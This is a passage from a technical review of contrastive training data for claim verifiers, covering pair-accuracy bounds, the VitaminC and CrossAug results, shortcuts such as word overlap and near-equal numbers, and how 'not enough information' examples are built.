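An unresponsive verifier can score 50% on contrastive pairs, but its pair accuracy is 0%. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a general form of pair accuracy for groups of similar examples in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. It counts a group of any size as correct only if the model gets every example in it right.

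Many studies report only ordinary accuracy, but that is enough to put limits on pair accuracy. Let B be the share of pairs with both verdicts right and S the share with exactly one right. Ordinary accuracy is then

a = B + S/2

S can't be negative, so B is at most a. S also can't exceed 1 − B, so a is at most (1 + B)/2, which rearranges to B ≥ 2a − 1. Together:

2a − 1 ≤ B ≤ a

Johnson and Marasović derive the same limits by counting examples. A verifier with 90% accuracy on 100 pairs makes 20 mistakes in 200 texts. The number of fully correct pairs then ranges from 80, if each mistake falls in a different pair, to 90, if the mistakes fall two to a pair. Below 50% accuracy, the lower limit on fully correct pairs is zero.

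A verifier's pair accuracy is at its lower limit when it never gets both verdicts in a pair wrong, as with an unresponsive verifier that picks one of the two labels. Aarnes and Setty's results are close to this limit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16,000 VitaminC examples. It wrongly refuted the supporting text in 1.2% of pairs and wrongly confirmed the refuting text in 2.5%, which gives an accuracy of 98.15% on the paired texts. Pair accuracy must then lie between 96.3% and 98.15%, and they measured 96.56%. Both verdicts were wrong in only about 0.3% of pairs. A weaker version of the model, trained on other data, had error rates of 15.0% and 31.5%. Its pair accuracy was 54.45%, within a possible range of 53.5% to 76.8%.

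For the invented revisions in VitaminC, where every claim has one supporting and one refuting text, the accuracies that Schuster and colleagues report imply these ranges:

| Verifier | Training data | Accuracy | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 79.2% | 58.4–79.2% |
| | VitaminC | 89.8% | 79.6–89.8% |
| | Both | 91.1% | 82.1–91.1% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 84.2% | 68.4–84.2% |
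| | VitaminC | 93.8% | 87.7–93.8% |
| | Both | 94.0% | 88.0–94.0% |

Even the smaller model trained only on FEVER got both texts right for at least 58% of the claims, while a verifier that ignored the evidence would have scored 0%. FEVER-trained ALBERT did far worse on the real revisions, where the answer often depends on a number. The smaller version scored 54.8%, less than five points above the baseline of always answering "supports". That score guarantees only that it got both texts right for at least about 10% of the claims.

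### What training on the pairs changed

Schuster and colleagues also measured the flip rate, the share of FEVER claims for which the verdict changed when they replaced the evidence with its contrastive counterpart. The table gives their results for three models. The adversarial set contains claims meant to fool FEVER-trained systems.

| Verifier | Training data | Flip rate | Real revisions | FEVER | Adversarial | Symmetric |
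|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | FEVER | 54.1% | 60.6% | 87.2% | 52.1% | 73.6% |
| | VitaminC | 72.5% | 85.8% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 90.2% |
| | Both | 84.0% | 84.7% | 87.6% | 64.8% | 90.7% |
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 55.5% | 54.8% | 95.1% | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| | VitaminC | 84.1% | 86.2% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 90.2% |
| | Both | 85.9% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 68.8% | 91.6% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 64.6% | 58.6% | 96.5% | 72.6% | 87.1% |
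| | VitaminC | 89.6% | 88.6% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 94.8% |
| | Both | 90.9% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

Training on VitaminC raised every model's flip rate by 18 to 29 points. Adding more ordinary data had a much smaller effect. When the large NLI dataset MNLI was added to FEVER, ALBERT-base's flip rate rose from 55.5% to 61.9%. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, because Schuster and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps.

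A verifier that changes its verdict when the evidence changes can still get the new verdict wrong. For example, it may switch to NEI when the new evidence plainly refutes the claim. The same study reports this error in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, when it was prompted with six worked examples. GPT-3 correctly accepted the claim that Turner Broadcasting System owns Cartoon Network when the evidence supported it. When given evidence that the Walt Disney Company was the owner, GPT-3 answered "neither" instead of rejecting the claim, and it did the same when given evidence that Disney was the only owner.

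The published flip rates don't separate right flips from wrong ones. Most were probably right, since pair accuracy on the invented revisions was at least 79.6% for every ALBERT model trained with VitaminC. The two measures don't cover quite the same claims. For the FEVER-trained ALBERT models, the flip rate is slightly below the lowest possible pair accuracy, which couldn't happen if both were measured on the same set. This is probably because the flip test uses only claims taken from FEVER, while the test set also includes the new claims that annotators wrote to oppose them.

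If a verifier's verdict on a claim changes with the evidence, it isn't ignoring the evidence for that claim. The share of claims where the verdict stays the same is therefore an upper limit on how often the verifier ignored the evidence in this test. For the ALBERT models, that limit is 35% to 45% after training on FEVER and 9% to 16% after training with VitaminC. The true shares may be lower, because the verdict can also stay the same when a verifier uses both texts but misjudges one.

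These comparisons favour VitaminC because both the flip test and the symmetric set pair FEVER claims with evidence that annotators rewrote, and a third of VitaminC was made the same way. Models trained on VitaminC had therefore already seen this style of editing, even though the test articles were new to them. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of training because a model might learn a simple rule that works only on examples of that kind.

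The adversarial set is a fairer test, and models trained only on VitaminC beat the FEVER-trained ones on it by 9 to 24 points. On MNLI, which is even less like the training data, ALBERT-xlarge scored 79% when trained only on VitaminC and 38% when trained only on FEVER. Guessing would score about a third. The gap was much smaller for BERT-base, which scored 66.7% with VitaminC and 61.9% with FEVER, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model.

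To separate the effect of the pairs from that of more data, Schuster and colleagues also trained models on a fixed total of 100,000 supported and refuted examples, varying the share from each dataset. They ran each mixture three times. The larger the share from VitaminC, the better the models did on both the adversarial and the symmetric sets.

Training on VitaminC alone had a cost. Accuracy on FEVER fell from 95.1% to 74.6% for ALBERT-base and by similar amounts for the larger model. One might blame the loss of FEVER's cues, but the NEI label probably accounts for more of it. The same ALBERT-base model was right on about 90% of the invented revisions and of the symmetric pairs, which are FEVER-style claims with the other two labels. If it did equally well on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims, and the three labels were equally common, its accuracy on the NEI claims must have been about

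3 × 74.6 − 2 × 90 ≈ 44%

NEI evidence also differs between the two datasets. In VitaminC, it is usually another version of the sentence that settles the claim. For FEVER, the researchers used a random neutral sentence from a search engine's top-ranked article.

Adding FEVER to the training data restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept the flip rate high, but it lowered the adversarial scores of all three models by between 1.6 and 11.5 points. This drop would be expected if the models had partly gone back to relying on the cues, because each FEVER claim still appears with only one label, and training on those claims still rewards using "did not" as a cue.

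These results clearly suggest that contrastive training does not teach verifiers to ignore evidence. A verifier gains nothing on the paired examples by judging the claim alone, and verifiers trained on those pairs changed their verdicts with the evidence far more often than verifiers trained on FEVER. The remark in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that fine-tuned verifiers ignore evidence therefore fits only the FEVER-trained models in this study, and even those changed their verdicts on more than half of the claims.

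### Generating the pairs automatically

VitaminC required annotators to read some 300,000 sentences. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, produce similar examples from FEVER without new annotation. Their method starts from a supported claim c with evidence e:

1. A language model, BART, rewrites the claim so that it becomes false. "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days" becomes "filmed less than 10 days". BART learned to do this from an existing collection of true claims and their false counterparts.
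2. A program finds the words that changed, looks for the same words in the evidence and makes the same replacement there. The evidence now gives the filming time as less than 10 days.
3. Combining the old and new claims with the old and new evidence gives four examples, two supported and two refuted.

If more than three words changed, the program skips the second step and keeps only the new claim with the old evidence, because longer replacements often produce nonsense. The method adds 58 examples for every 100 in the original data.

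Gardner and colleagues warned that generating contrastive examples automatically usually requires a model that can already do the task. CrossAug partly avoids this problem because swapping a phrase in both texts reverses the verdict without a model having to judge the evidence. It still relies on BART to write a claim that is actually false.

Lee and colleagues trained BERT-base on the enlarged dataset with the ordinary loss, and tested what each kind of new example contributed. The scores are averages over five runs:

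| Training | FEVER development set | Symmetric | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| With paraphrased claims | 84.3% | 59.0% | 52.5% |
| With new claims, old evidence | 85.7% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| With new evidence only | 85.9% | 67.1% | 51.5% |
| Full CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% | 51.8% |
| Product of experts, FEVER only | 86.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% |

The third and fourth rows make the most useful comparison. Pairing a new claim with the old evidence gives one evidence text two verdicts, but each claim still has only one, so a model can predict the verdict from the claim's wording as well as before. These pairs added 2.2 points on the symmetric set. Pairing new evidence with an old claim gives the claim two verdicts, and these pairs added 8.3 points, compared with 10.1 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from the kind of pair the 50% proof covers.

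On the adversarial set, however, every method that added data gained about two points, and plain paraphrasing gained the most, so the improvement can't be credited to the contrast in the evidence pairs.

The 50% limit doesn't hold for the enlarged dataset as a whole, because the method builds only on supported claims. FEVER's refuted claims, including their many negations, still appear with only one verdict. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, reports that CLEVER beats CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims. CrossAug is most useful when data is scarce. BERT trained with CrossAug on 1% of FEVER's training examples, about 2,400, did better on the symmetric set than BERT trained on all of FEVER without it. Product of experts brought little or no improvement at that size.

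CrossAug's edits to the evidence also leave a new cue in the data. In each group of four, the supporting text contains the claim's key phrase word for word, and the refuting text has a different phrase in its place. A verifier could tell the two apart by looking for that phrase, without working out what either text means.

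## Shortcuts that survive contrastive training

Even a crude rule for comparing the claim with the evidence can give the two texts in a pair different verdicts, so the 50% limit doesn't apply to it. A verifier could therefore get every contrastive pair right using a method that fails elsewhere.

### Word overlap

The simplest such method is counting the words that the claim and the evidence share. One revision in VitaminC changed a sentence about the parents of the boxer Diego Corrales, replacing Puerto Rican with African American for his father and Dominican with Mexican for his mother. An annotator wrote the claim "Diego Corrales' father was African American and his mother Mexican". Leaving aside the page title, the new sentence contains eight of the claim's ten words and the old one contains five.

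Suppose a verifier outputs "supports" when the evidence contains at least seven of the ten words, and "refutes" otherwise. The annotator wrote the first claim below, and the other two are invented.

| Claim | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Father African American, mother Mexican | 5 words: refutes (right) | 8 words: supports (right) |
| Father Puerto Rican, mother Dominican | 8 words: supports (right) | 5 words: refutes (right) |
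| Father Mexican, mother African American | 5 words: refutes (right) | 8 words: supports (wrong) |

The rule has a pair accuracy and a flip rate of 100% on the first two claims. But it doesn't distinguish one parent from the other, so it accepts the third claim even though the evidence sentence refutes it. Training on pairs like the first two would never penalise this mistake.

Schuster and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their claim writers not to copy from the evidence. When an edit raised the number of coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444, the writer claimed that there had been more than 400. The sentences before and after the edit share the same words with this claim, since neither contains "400", so an overlap rule gives both the same label and gets exactly one right.

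This technique works for numbers but not for nationalities or names, because a claim can't give an upper or lower limit for them. Claims about people and other named things made up 23% of the sampled claims from real revisions and 58% of those from invented ones. Half of the claims about invented revisions also came directly from FEVER, whose writers never received the instruction.

To check the result, the team measured what share of two-word phrases each claim had in common with its evidence. Supporting evidence overlapped with claims only slightly more than refuting evidence did, much as in FEVER. A rule that applied one overlap threshold to every claim would therefore do poorly. But these figures pool all the claims, which can hide a consistent difference between the supporting and refuting texts for each claim. If every supporting text shared one more phrase with its claim than the refuting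 text did, while the number of shared phrases varied by ten from claim to claim, the two overall distributions would look nearly the same, but a verifier that had learned to detect the extra phrase would still be right every time.

Schuster and colleagues don't report the difference within pairs, so their figures don't show how well such a rule would work. They also don't report results for an evidence-only classifier, which would have measured the cues left by revisions with a single claim.

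Two of their other tests give indirect evidence. One uses 186 FEVER claims rewritten to include trigger words that push models towards a wrong verdict. The other uses ANLI, an NLI dataset written to fool trained models. Guessing on ANLI would be right about a third of the time.

| Verifier | Training data | Trigger words | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 3.3% | 32.9% |
| | MNLI | 68.8% | 30.6% |
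| | VitaminC | 86.7% | 37.3% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| | MNLI | 72.6% | 36.4% |
| | VitaminC | 67.2% | 42.7% |

Training on VitaminC helped a great deal with trigger words, but so did training on MNLI, which has no contrastive evidence pairs, and the trigger-word test set is small enough for scores to vary widely. On ANLI, the VitaminC-trained models did best but still got most examples wrong. Surviving shortcuts may explain some of these errors, but ANLI is also hard, and its scores don't show which rule a model followed.

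### Numbers that are nearly equal

Aarnes and Setty found a specific shortcut in a verifier trained on contrastive data. In their pairs, the evidence stays the same and the claim changes, which is the reverse of VitaminC. They took QuanTemp, a dataset of real claims containing numbers, and edited the numbers in six ways: writing digits as words, adding "about", giving a range, substituting a random number, reversing the sign and masking the number with # symbols. Some of these edits leave a true claim true, while others make it false. They then fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on different selections of these edits.

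The table shows accuracy on claims that were true before the edit.

| Edits used in training | Now false: wrong number in words | Now false: random number | Now false: number hidden | Still true: number in words | Still true: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Random numbers | 76.9% | 97.7% | 58.8% | 94.9% | 18.4% |
| Numbers in words | 97.2% | 96.8% | 21.8% | 94.9% | 34.2% |
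| All six | 96.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

The model trained on unedited claims still accepted nearly all of them after the numbers in the claims were changed. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary fine-tuning taught it to confirm the claim's surface form. But a model that ignored the claim and judged from the evidence alone would produce the same result, since the evidence didn't change. Aarnes and Setty removed the verdict summaries from QuanTemp's evidence, but the remaining text could still hint at the verdict.

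Their edited data only partly rules this out. A true claim's evidence appears with both labels, but a false claim's evidence always appears with the label "false", because the claim stays false under every edit. This applies to the roughly 72% of original training claims that are false.

Training on random numbers alone taught the model to reject changed numbers, even in many claims that were still true. For example, it rejected more than four in five claims that gave a range containing the true figure, such as 25 to 35 million when the figure was 30 million. Training on all six edits fixed this and brought accuracy on the edits that made a claim false to 97.7%.

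Those results suggest that the verifier trained on all six edits compares quantities well. Aarnes and Setty then tested it on the numerical part of VitaminC, where the evidence changes instead of the claim.

| Training data | VitaminC accuracy | Pair accuracy | Refuting text wrongly confirmed | Supporting text wrongly refuted | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | – |
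| QuanTemp with edited claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 98.2% |

Training on edited claims made the model worse at VitaminC than it was without fine-tuning. Ordinary accuracy fell by 12.6 points, which understates the decline. Pair accuracy fell further, by 29.8 points, because most of the mistakes were in different pairs.

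Aarnes and Setty examined the 1,426 pairs that only the fine-tuned model got wrong. In a typical mistake, it accepted the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million when the evidence gave $24.9 million. The model was checking whether the two numbers were roughly equal rather than whether one exceeded the other. That rule had worked in training because the edits that made a claim false moved its number away from the one in the evidence.

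Part of the decline may also come from the loss of reasoning before the verdict. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning first. Afterwards it gave only the verdict, even when the prompt asked for reasoning. A prompt with step-by-step instructions lowered pair accuracy to 46.2%. A prompt warning that close numbers don't satisfy a limit raised it to 69.2%, recovering about half of the decline. The warning helped too much for lost reasoning to be the whole explanation.

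Fine-tuning on VitaminC almost eliminated the mistake, probably because so many of the dataset's claims state limits. The improvement over the untuned model is smaller than it looks, because the untuned model gave no readable verdict on 704 of the 11,887 examples and these were counted as errors. It was right on 96.7% of the rest.

The VitaminC-trained model did much worse on QuanTemp, at 80.9%. It scored 72.7% on claims whose number had been rewritten without changing its value, and 57.9% on claims whose number was hidden. Neither result clearly shows a shortcut. The median length of the evidence is 535 words in QuanTemp and 26 in VitaminC, so the model may have struggled with long texts. The correct label for a claim with a hidden number is also debatable, because QuanTemp's labels here are only "true" and "false", and a claim that the unemployment rate fell to "####" isn't obviously false.

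Training on both datasets gave the best results on each. Models still used the rough-equality rule after training on one kind of contrastive pair but not the other, so the remedy was to train on more varied pairs.

### When the contrast disappears before training

Filtering can easily remove a dataset's contrast. The duplicate filter removed half of Aarnes and Setty's VitaminC sample and left each claim with a single label. Every remaining sentence still came from VitaminC, but training could now reward judging by the claim alone.

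The filter worked properly on ordinary data. When Aarnes and Setty changed it to compare labels as well as claims, QuanTemp's training set changed by only 234 examples, about 1%, while 15,952 of the 16,000 examples in the VitaminC sample remained.

Random sampling would have done similar damage less visibly. They drew the 16,000 examples from 77,568 available. Had they picked examples one at a time, each example's partner would have had only about a one in five chance (16,000 / 77,568) of also being picked, so the sample would have had the intended size but mostly broken pairs. They avoided this by drawing whole revisions. Checking just before training how many claims still appear with two labels would catch both errors.

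### What edited training data leaves out

Researchers in natural language inference had already found that training on edited examples, which they call counterfactually augmented data, has uneven benefits. In the best-known dataset, annotators started from 2,266 SNLI examples and edited the premise and the hypothesis separately to produce each of the other two labels. *PairCFR* (2024), which describes a method for training on these pairs with a contrastive loss, reports four edits per example and 9,064 in all.

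Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether the edits help more than the same number of new examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three training sets and tested it on MNLI, whose premises come from many kinds of text:

- 1,700 original examples
- those 1,700 with their edits, 8,300 in total
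- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples

Adding edits to the originals helped, but training on 8,300 ordinary examples worked just as well. On a test of negation, the model trained with edits did worse than both the model trained on the originals alone and the one trained on the ordinary examples. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label but misleads a model that associates "not" with contradiction.

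Huang and colleagues point to the lack of variety in minimal edits. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. They see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if making one takes an annotator as long as writing a new example, but they still recommend edited examples for testing.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more specific explanation. Suppose a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An annotator turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it seems irrelevant to the label. But the number of children matters as much as what they are doing,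 since changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

A small calculation shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose two genuine features have average values ya and yb, so that both predict the label. An edit reverses the first feature and the label but leaves the second feature alone. Averaged over the original and the edited example, the product of the label and each feature is:

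first feature: (y · ya + (−y) · (−ya)) / 2 = a

second feature: (y · yb + (−y) · yb) / 2 = 0

Pairing removes the link between the label and any feature that stays the same within a pair. This neutralises misleading cues, but also genuine features that the edits leave unchanged. Joshi and He prove that a simple linear model can be less accurate when trained with edits that cover too little of the genuine signal than when trained without edits.

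They tested this on real data by sorting the SNLI edits into types. They trained each model below on 1,400 examples, and every edited set contained 700 originals and one edited version of each.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: phrase replaced | Test: number changed | Test: negation | Test: words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
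| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words improved on the type of edit they had seen and usually got worse on the others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because such replacements include many kinds of change.

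The edits also strengthened two familiar cues. Compared with the original data, a larger share of hypotheses containing a negation word were labelled "contradiction", and a larger share of pairs where the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words were labelled "entailment". Models trained with or without edits scored below 10% on HANS examples where the words match but the hypothesis doesn't follow. This is the most direct evidence that word overlap can survive training on contrastive examples, although it concerns NLI models with small training sets, not claim verifiers.

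Some results favour edited data. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Training on edits also worked better than training on ordinary examples when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. In a question-answering dataset, replacing part of the training data with word-level edits improved accuracy on all five types of edit they tested, by up to 12 points. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that models classifying the sentiment of reviews generalise better when trained on looser, more varied rewrites than on minimal edits, though the rewrites still need to stay fairly close to the originals.

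VitaminC also differs from the edited SNLI data in ways that should help. It is far larger, and most of its edits come from Wikipedia's editors, who were correcting facts rather than looking for the quickest way to reverse a label. In a test like Huang and colleagues', increasing the share of VitaminC's pairs in a training set of fixed size improved results. The negative findings from NLI therefore don't rule out that VitaminC's pairs are better than ordinary data, but they are a reason to expect weaknesses on kinds of change that are rare in Wikipedia's edits.

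### Checking only the most prominent part of a claim

A claim often asserts several things at once, and a verifier may check only the most obvious one. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, call this salient-constraint checking. A constraint is any one thing the claim asserts. A careful verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint:

accept if E supports c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ

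The shortcut tests only c*, the constraint that a reader can check most directly against a single piece of evidence:

accept if E supports c*

Many datasets create false claims by changing one prominent element of a true claim, such as a number or a name. The false part is then c*, while in the true claims the evidence supports every part, including c*. The two methods therefore give the same verdict on every example, so neither accuracy nor a training loss computed from the labels can distinguish them.

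The same argument applies to some of VitaminC. The first claim about the Prius asserts both a sales figure and a share of Toyota's hybrid sales. The old sentence supports both parts, and the new one refutes both. A verifier that checks only the sales figure therefore labels the claim correctly against either text, and the same check works for the opposed claim. A pair would expose this shortcut only if one of its texts supported one part of the claim and refuted the other.

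Liu and colleagues built claims of this kind from three scientific datasets, covering clinical trial reports, tables and charts:

1. GPT-5-mini lists five facts stated directly in the evidence.
2. It writes three statements that each combine at least two of the facts, then three broader conclusions that each combine at least two of those statements.
3. It makes one of the statements or conclusions false, leaving the five facts alone.
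4. It writes a claim based on the false version.
5. One of the researchers checks that the evidence clearly rules the claim out.

Of the 685 generated claims, 583 were kept. One is based on a breast cancer trial that required HER2-positive tumours larger than 2 cm and admitted only Japanese women. The claim gives the tumour type and size correctly but says that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". This example is easier than those the method is meant to produce, because a single line of the trial report is enough to refute it.

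The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted. In each cell, the first figure is for the dataset's own false claims and the second is for the new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% → 11.3% | 7.0% → 9.0% | 7.5% → 12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9% → 15.3% | 8.0% → 17.5% | 15.5% → 26.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.9% → 23.2% | 12.0% → 23.0% | 12.2% → 36.6% |
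| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9% → 26.6% | 19.0% → 33.0% | 40.8% → 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% → 26.1% | 11.0% → 26.0% | 12.7% → 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4% → 17.7% | 8.5% → 16.5% | 9.4% → 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% → 13.8% | 7.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 15.3% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 8.9% → 14.1% |

All eight models accepted more of the new claims on all three datasets, on average about twice as many. With about 200 claims per dataset, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the overall pattern is too consistent for that. Low acceptance doesn't always mean careful checking, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the true claims about charts.

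These results clearly show that the models accept too many of the new claims, but the reason is less certain. A model that tried to check every constraint but made mistakes when combining facts would also accept too many. Two of the study's findings support this explanation. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently improve their performance, but adding the statements that combined those facts did. And when Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, it accepted fewer of the new claims but also rejected more true ones. The models were also more likely to accept true claims that combined several facts than ordinary true claims, so they may simply tend to accept claims of this type.

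The study tested general-purpose models following a prompt, and didn't test any verifier trained on VitaminC, so the claim that contrastive training leaves this shortcut in place is an inference from how the pairs are built. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on claims of the new kind, both with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, but the model became more likely to reject claims in general without getting better at combining facts.

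## Missing evidence and the "not enough information" verdict

The shortcuts described so far mostly affect the choice between "supports" and "refutes". A verifier can also learn a shortcut for the third verdict, NEI, which relies on a cue in the evidence rather than in the claim. Verifiers still handle NEI poorly on real claims. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the second public AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims labelled NEI or "conflicting evidence".

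Whether a claim counts as "not enough information" (NEI) depends on the text it is paired with. In an example from Atanasova and colleagues, the claim is that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001. A sentence dating the film to 1 October 2011 refutes the claim, but the same sentence without the year does not settle it. To create NEI examples, dataset builders therefore have to choose a text that fails to settle each claim, and a verifier can learn to recognise traces of that choice.

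Thorne and colleagues ran into this problem with FEVER's first baseline. They replaced the missing evidence with either random Wikipedia sentences or sentences from the page their search ranked closest to the claim. When given the annotators' evidence, the verifier trained on random sentences was more accurate, at 88.0% against 80.8%. When given retrieved sentences, it was less accurate, at 50.4% against 52.1%. The gap widened to 23.5% against 32.6% when a verdict counted only if the system had also found the right evidence. Search results are usually on the claim's topic, so a verifier that has learned to answer NEI to off-topic text is poorly prepared for them. Thorne and colleagues found that it labeled related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

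### A verdict learned from blank fields

The clearest case of such a shortcut is in Kumar's June 2026 study of small biomedical verifiers. Kumar fine-tuned three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a relative of BERT for biomedical text, on 1,008 SciFact examples. All 243 NEI examples had an empty evidence field, while the other 765 all had evidence, averaging more than 200 characters. The test set had the same pattern, so a program that only checked whether the field was blank would identify every NEI example.

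All four models scored 100 F1 on NEI. Kumar then tested them on HealthVer, which has no blank fields. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2021) built that dataset in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* by pairing COVID-19 claims from web search results with statements from scientific abstracts. They encouraged annotators to choose NEI evidence that was relevant but not enough to decide the claim. Kumar also ran the experiment in reverse, training on 1,008 HealthVer examples.

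| Model | Trained on SciFact: NEI F1 on SciFact | Trained on SciFact: NEI F1 on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer: NEI F1 on SciFact | Macro-F1, SciFact to HealthVer | Macro-F1, HealthVer to SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 100 | 0.3 | 67.1 | 31.5 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 8.0 | 63.1 | 36.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 27.5 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 20.1 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 69.3 |

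HealthVer's test set has 727 NEI examples. The SciFact-trained BioLinkBERT answered NEI to one of them, "supports" to 647 and "refutes" to 79.

The SciFact-trained models did not ignore evidence altogether. On the training data, answering NEI to every blank field and "supports" to everything else would be right 72.9% of the time, since 243 examples are NEI and 492 are supported. Mistral scored 87.6% on the test set, so it could also tell many refuted claims from supported ones. The wording of the claims can't explain much of that, because a claim-only classifier that Wadden and colleagues trained on SciFact scored 44.5%, only a little above the 41% of development claims that carry the most common label. Mistral therefore seems to have used the evidence to choose between "supports" and "refutes", and to have recognised NEI from the blank field.

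The blank fields also account for Mistral's lead over GPT-4o in macro-F1 on SciFact (88.4 to 85.6). When F1 is averaged over only "supports" and "refutes", GPT-4o leads 87.3 to 82.6.

The empty fields result from a later choice about what to feed the model, although Kumar describes them as part of SciFact's construction. For NEI claims, Wadden and colleagues gave their own verifier the sentences of the cited abstract that were most similar to the claim. The fields become blank only if a developer uses nothing but the annotated evidence sentences. Kumar's contribution was to measure the damage from blank fields. Sarrouti and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that SciFact and FEVER supply no evidence for NEI claims, and gave this as a reason for including some in HealthVer.

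Training on HealthVer transferred far better than training on SciFact for three of the four models. Kumar concludes that the collapse happens in only one direction, which would rule out a general difference between the datasets as the cause. But Qwen2.5-3B contradicts this, with a lower macro-F1 going from HealthVer to SciFact than the other way. The two tests also differ in difficulty, because a SciFact-trained model has to recognise inconclusive text on HealthVer, while a HealthVer-trained model only has to answer NEI to a blank field on SciFact. Good scores on SciFact's blank fields therefore don't show that a model can judge whether evidence is sufficient.

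The datasets define support differently. HealthVer's annotators labelled a claim "supports" if the evidence supported one part of it and neither supported nor refuted the rest, whereas a stricter verifier would answer "not enough information".

These results weaken Kumar's remark that fine-tuning teaches models to attend to evidence rather than prior knowledge. The remark is based on examples with a blank evidence field, such as the claim about statins. On HealthVer, where the evidence is present but inconclusive, GPT-4o had an NEI F1 of 63.1, while the Mistral trained on SciFact had only 20.1. GPT-4o also scored higher on blank fields than the Mistral trained on HealthVer, at 82.3 against 74.3, so fine-tuning without the shortcut gave no advantage even on the kind of example Kumar relied on.

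Another of Kumar's examples shows Mistral misreading evidence it did have. The claim was that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, but the evidence showed that female prisoners are more likely to do so. GPT-4o answered "refutes", while Mistral missed the reversal. Kumar suggests that Mistral relied on the words "ten times".

### Five ways to make an NEI example

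Blank fields are an extreme case. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, from May 2026, compares several ways of making NEI examples under a test protocol called NEI-CAP. The researchers built versions of SciFact that differ only in the evidence for NEI claims, using five families of text:

- **Placeholder:** a fixed or empty marker that there is no evidence.
- **Position-biased:** a sentence from a predictable place in an abstract that doesn't settle the claim.
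- **Random:** text about something else.
- **Near-miss:** text that BM25, a standard search formula, ranks highly because it shares words with the claim, but that doesn't settle it.
- **Cited:** text from an abstract cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it.

Near-miss and cited texts could happen to support or refute a claim, so two annotators checked 250 of them. They judged that 223 (89.2%) were insufficient, 5.6% supported the claim and 5.2% refuted it. They agreed on 94.4% of the labels before discussion. Removing off-topic texts and claims that appeared in training left 54 audited examples for testing.

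The table shows results for DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. All columns give NEI F1 except the last, which gives the share of the audited examples that the model labelled NEI.

| NEI examples in training | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 100 | 94.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Position-biased | 100 | 100 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
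| Random | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 29.4 | 21.6% |
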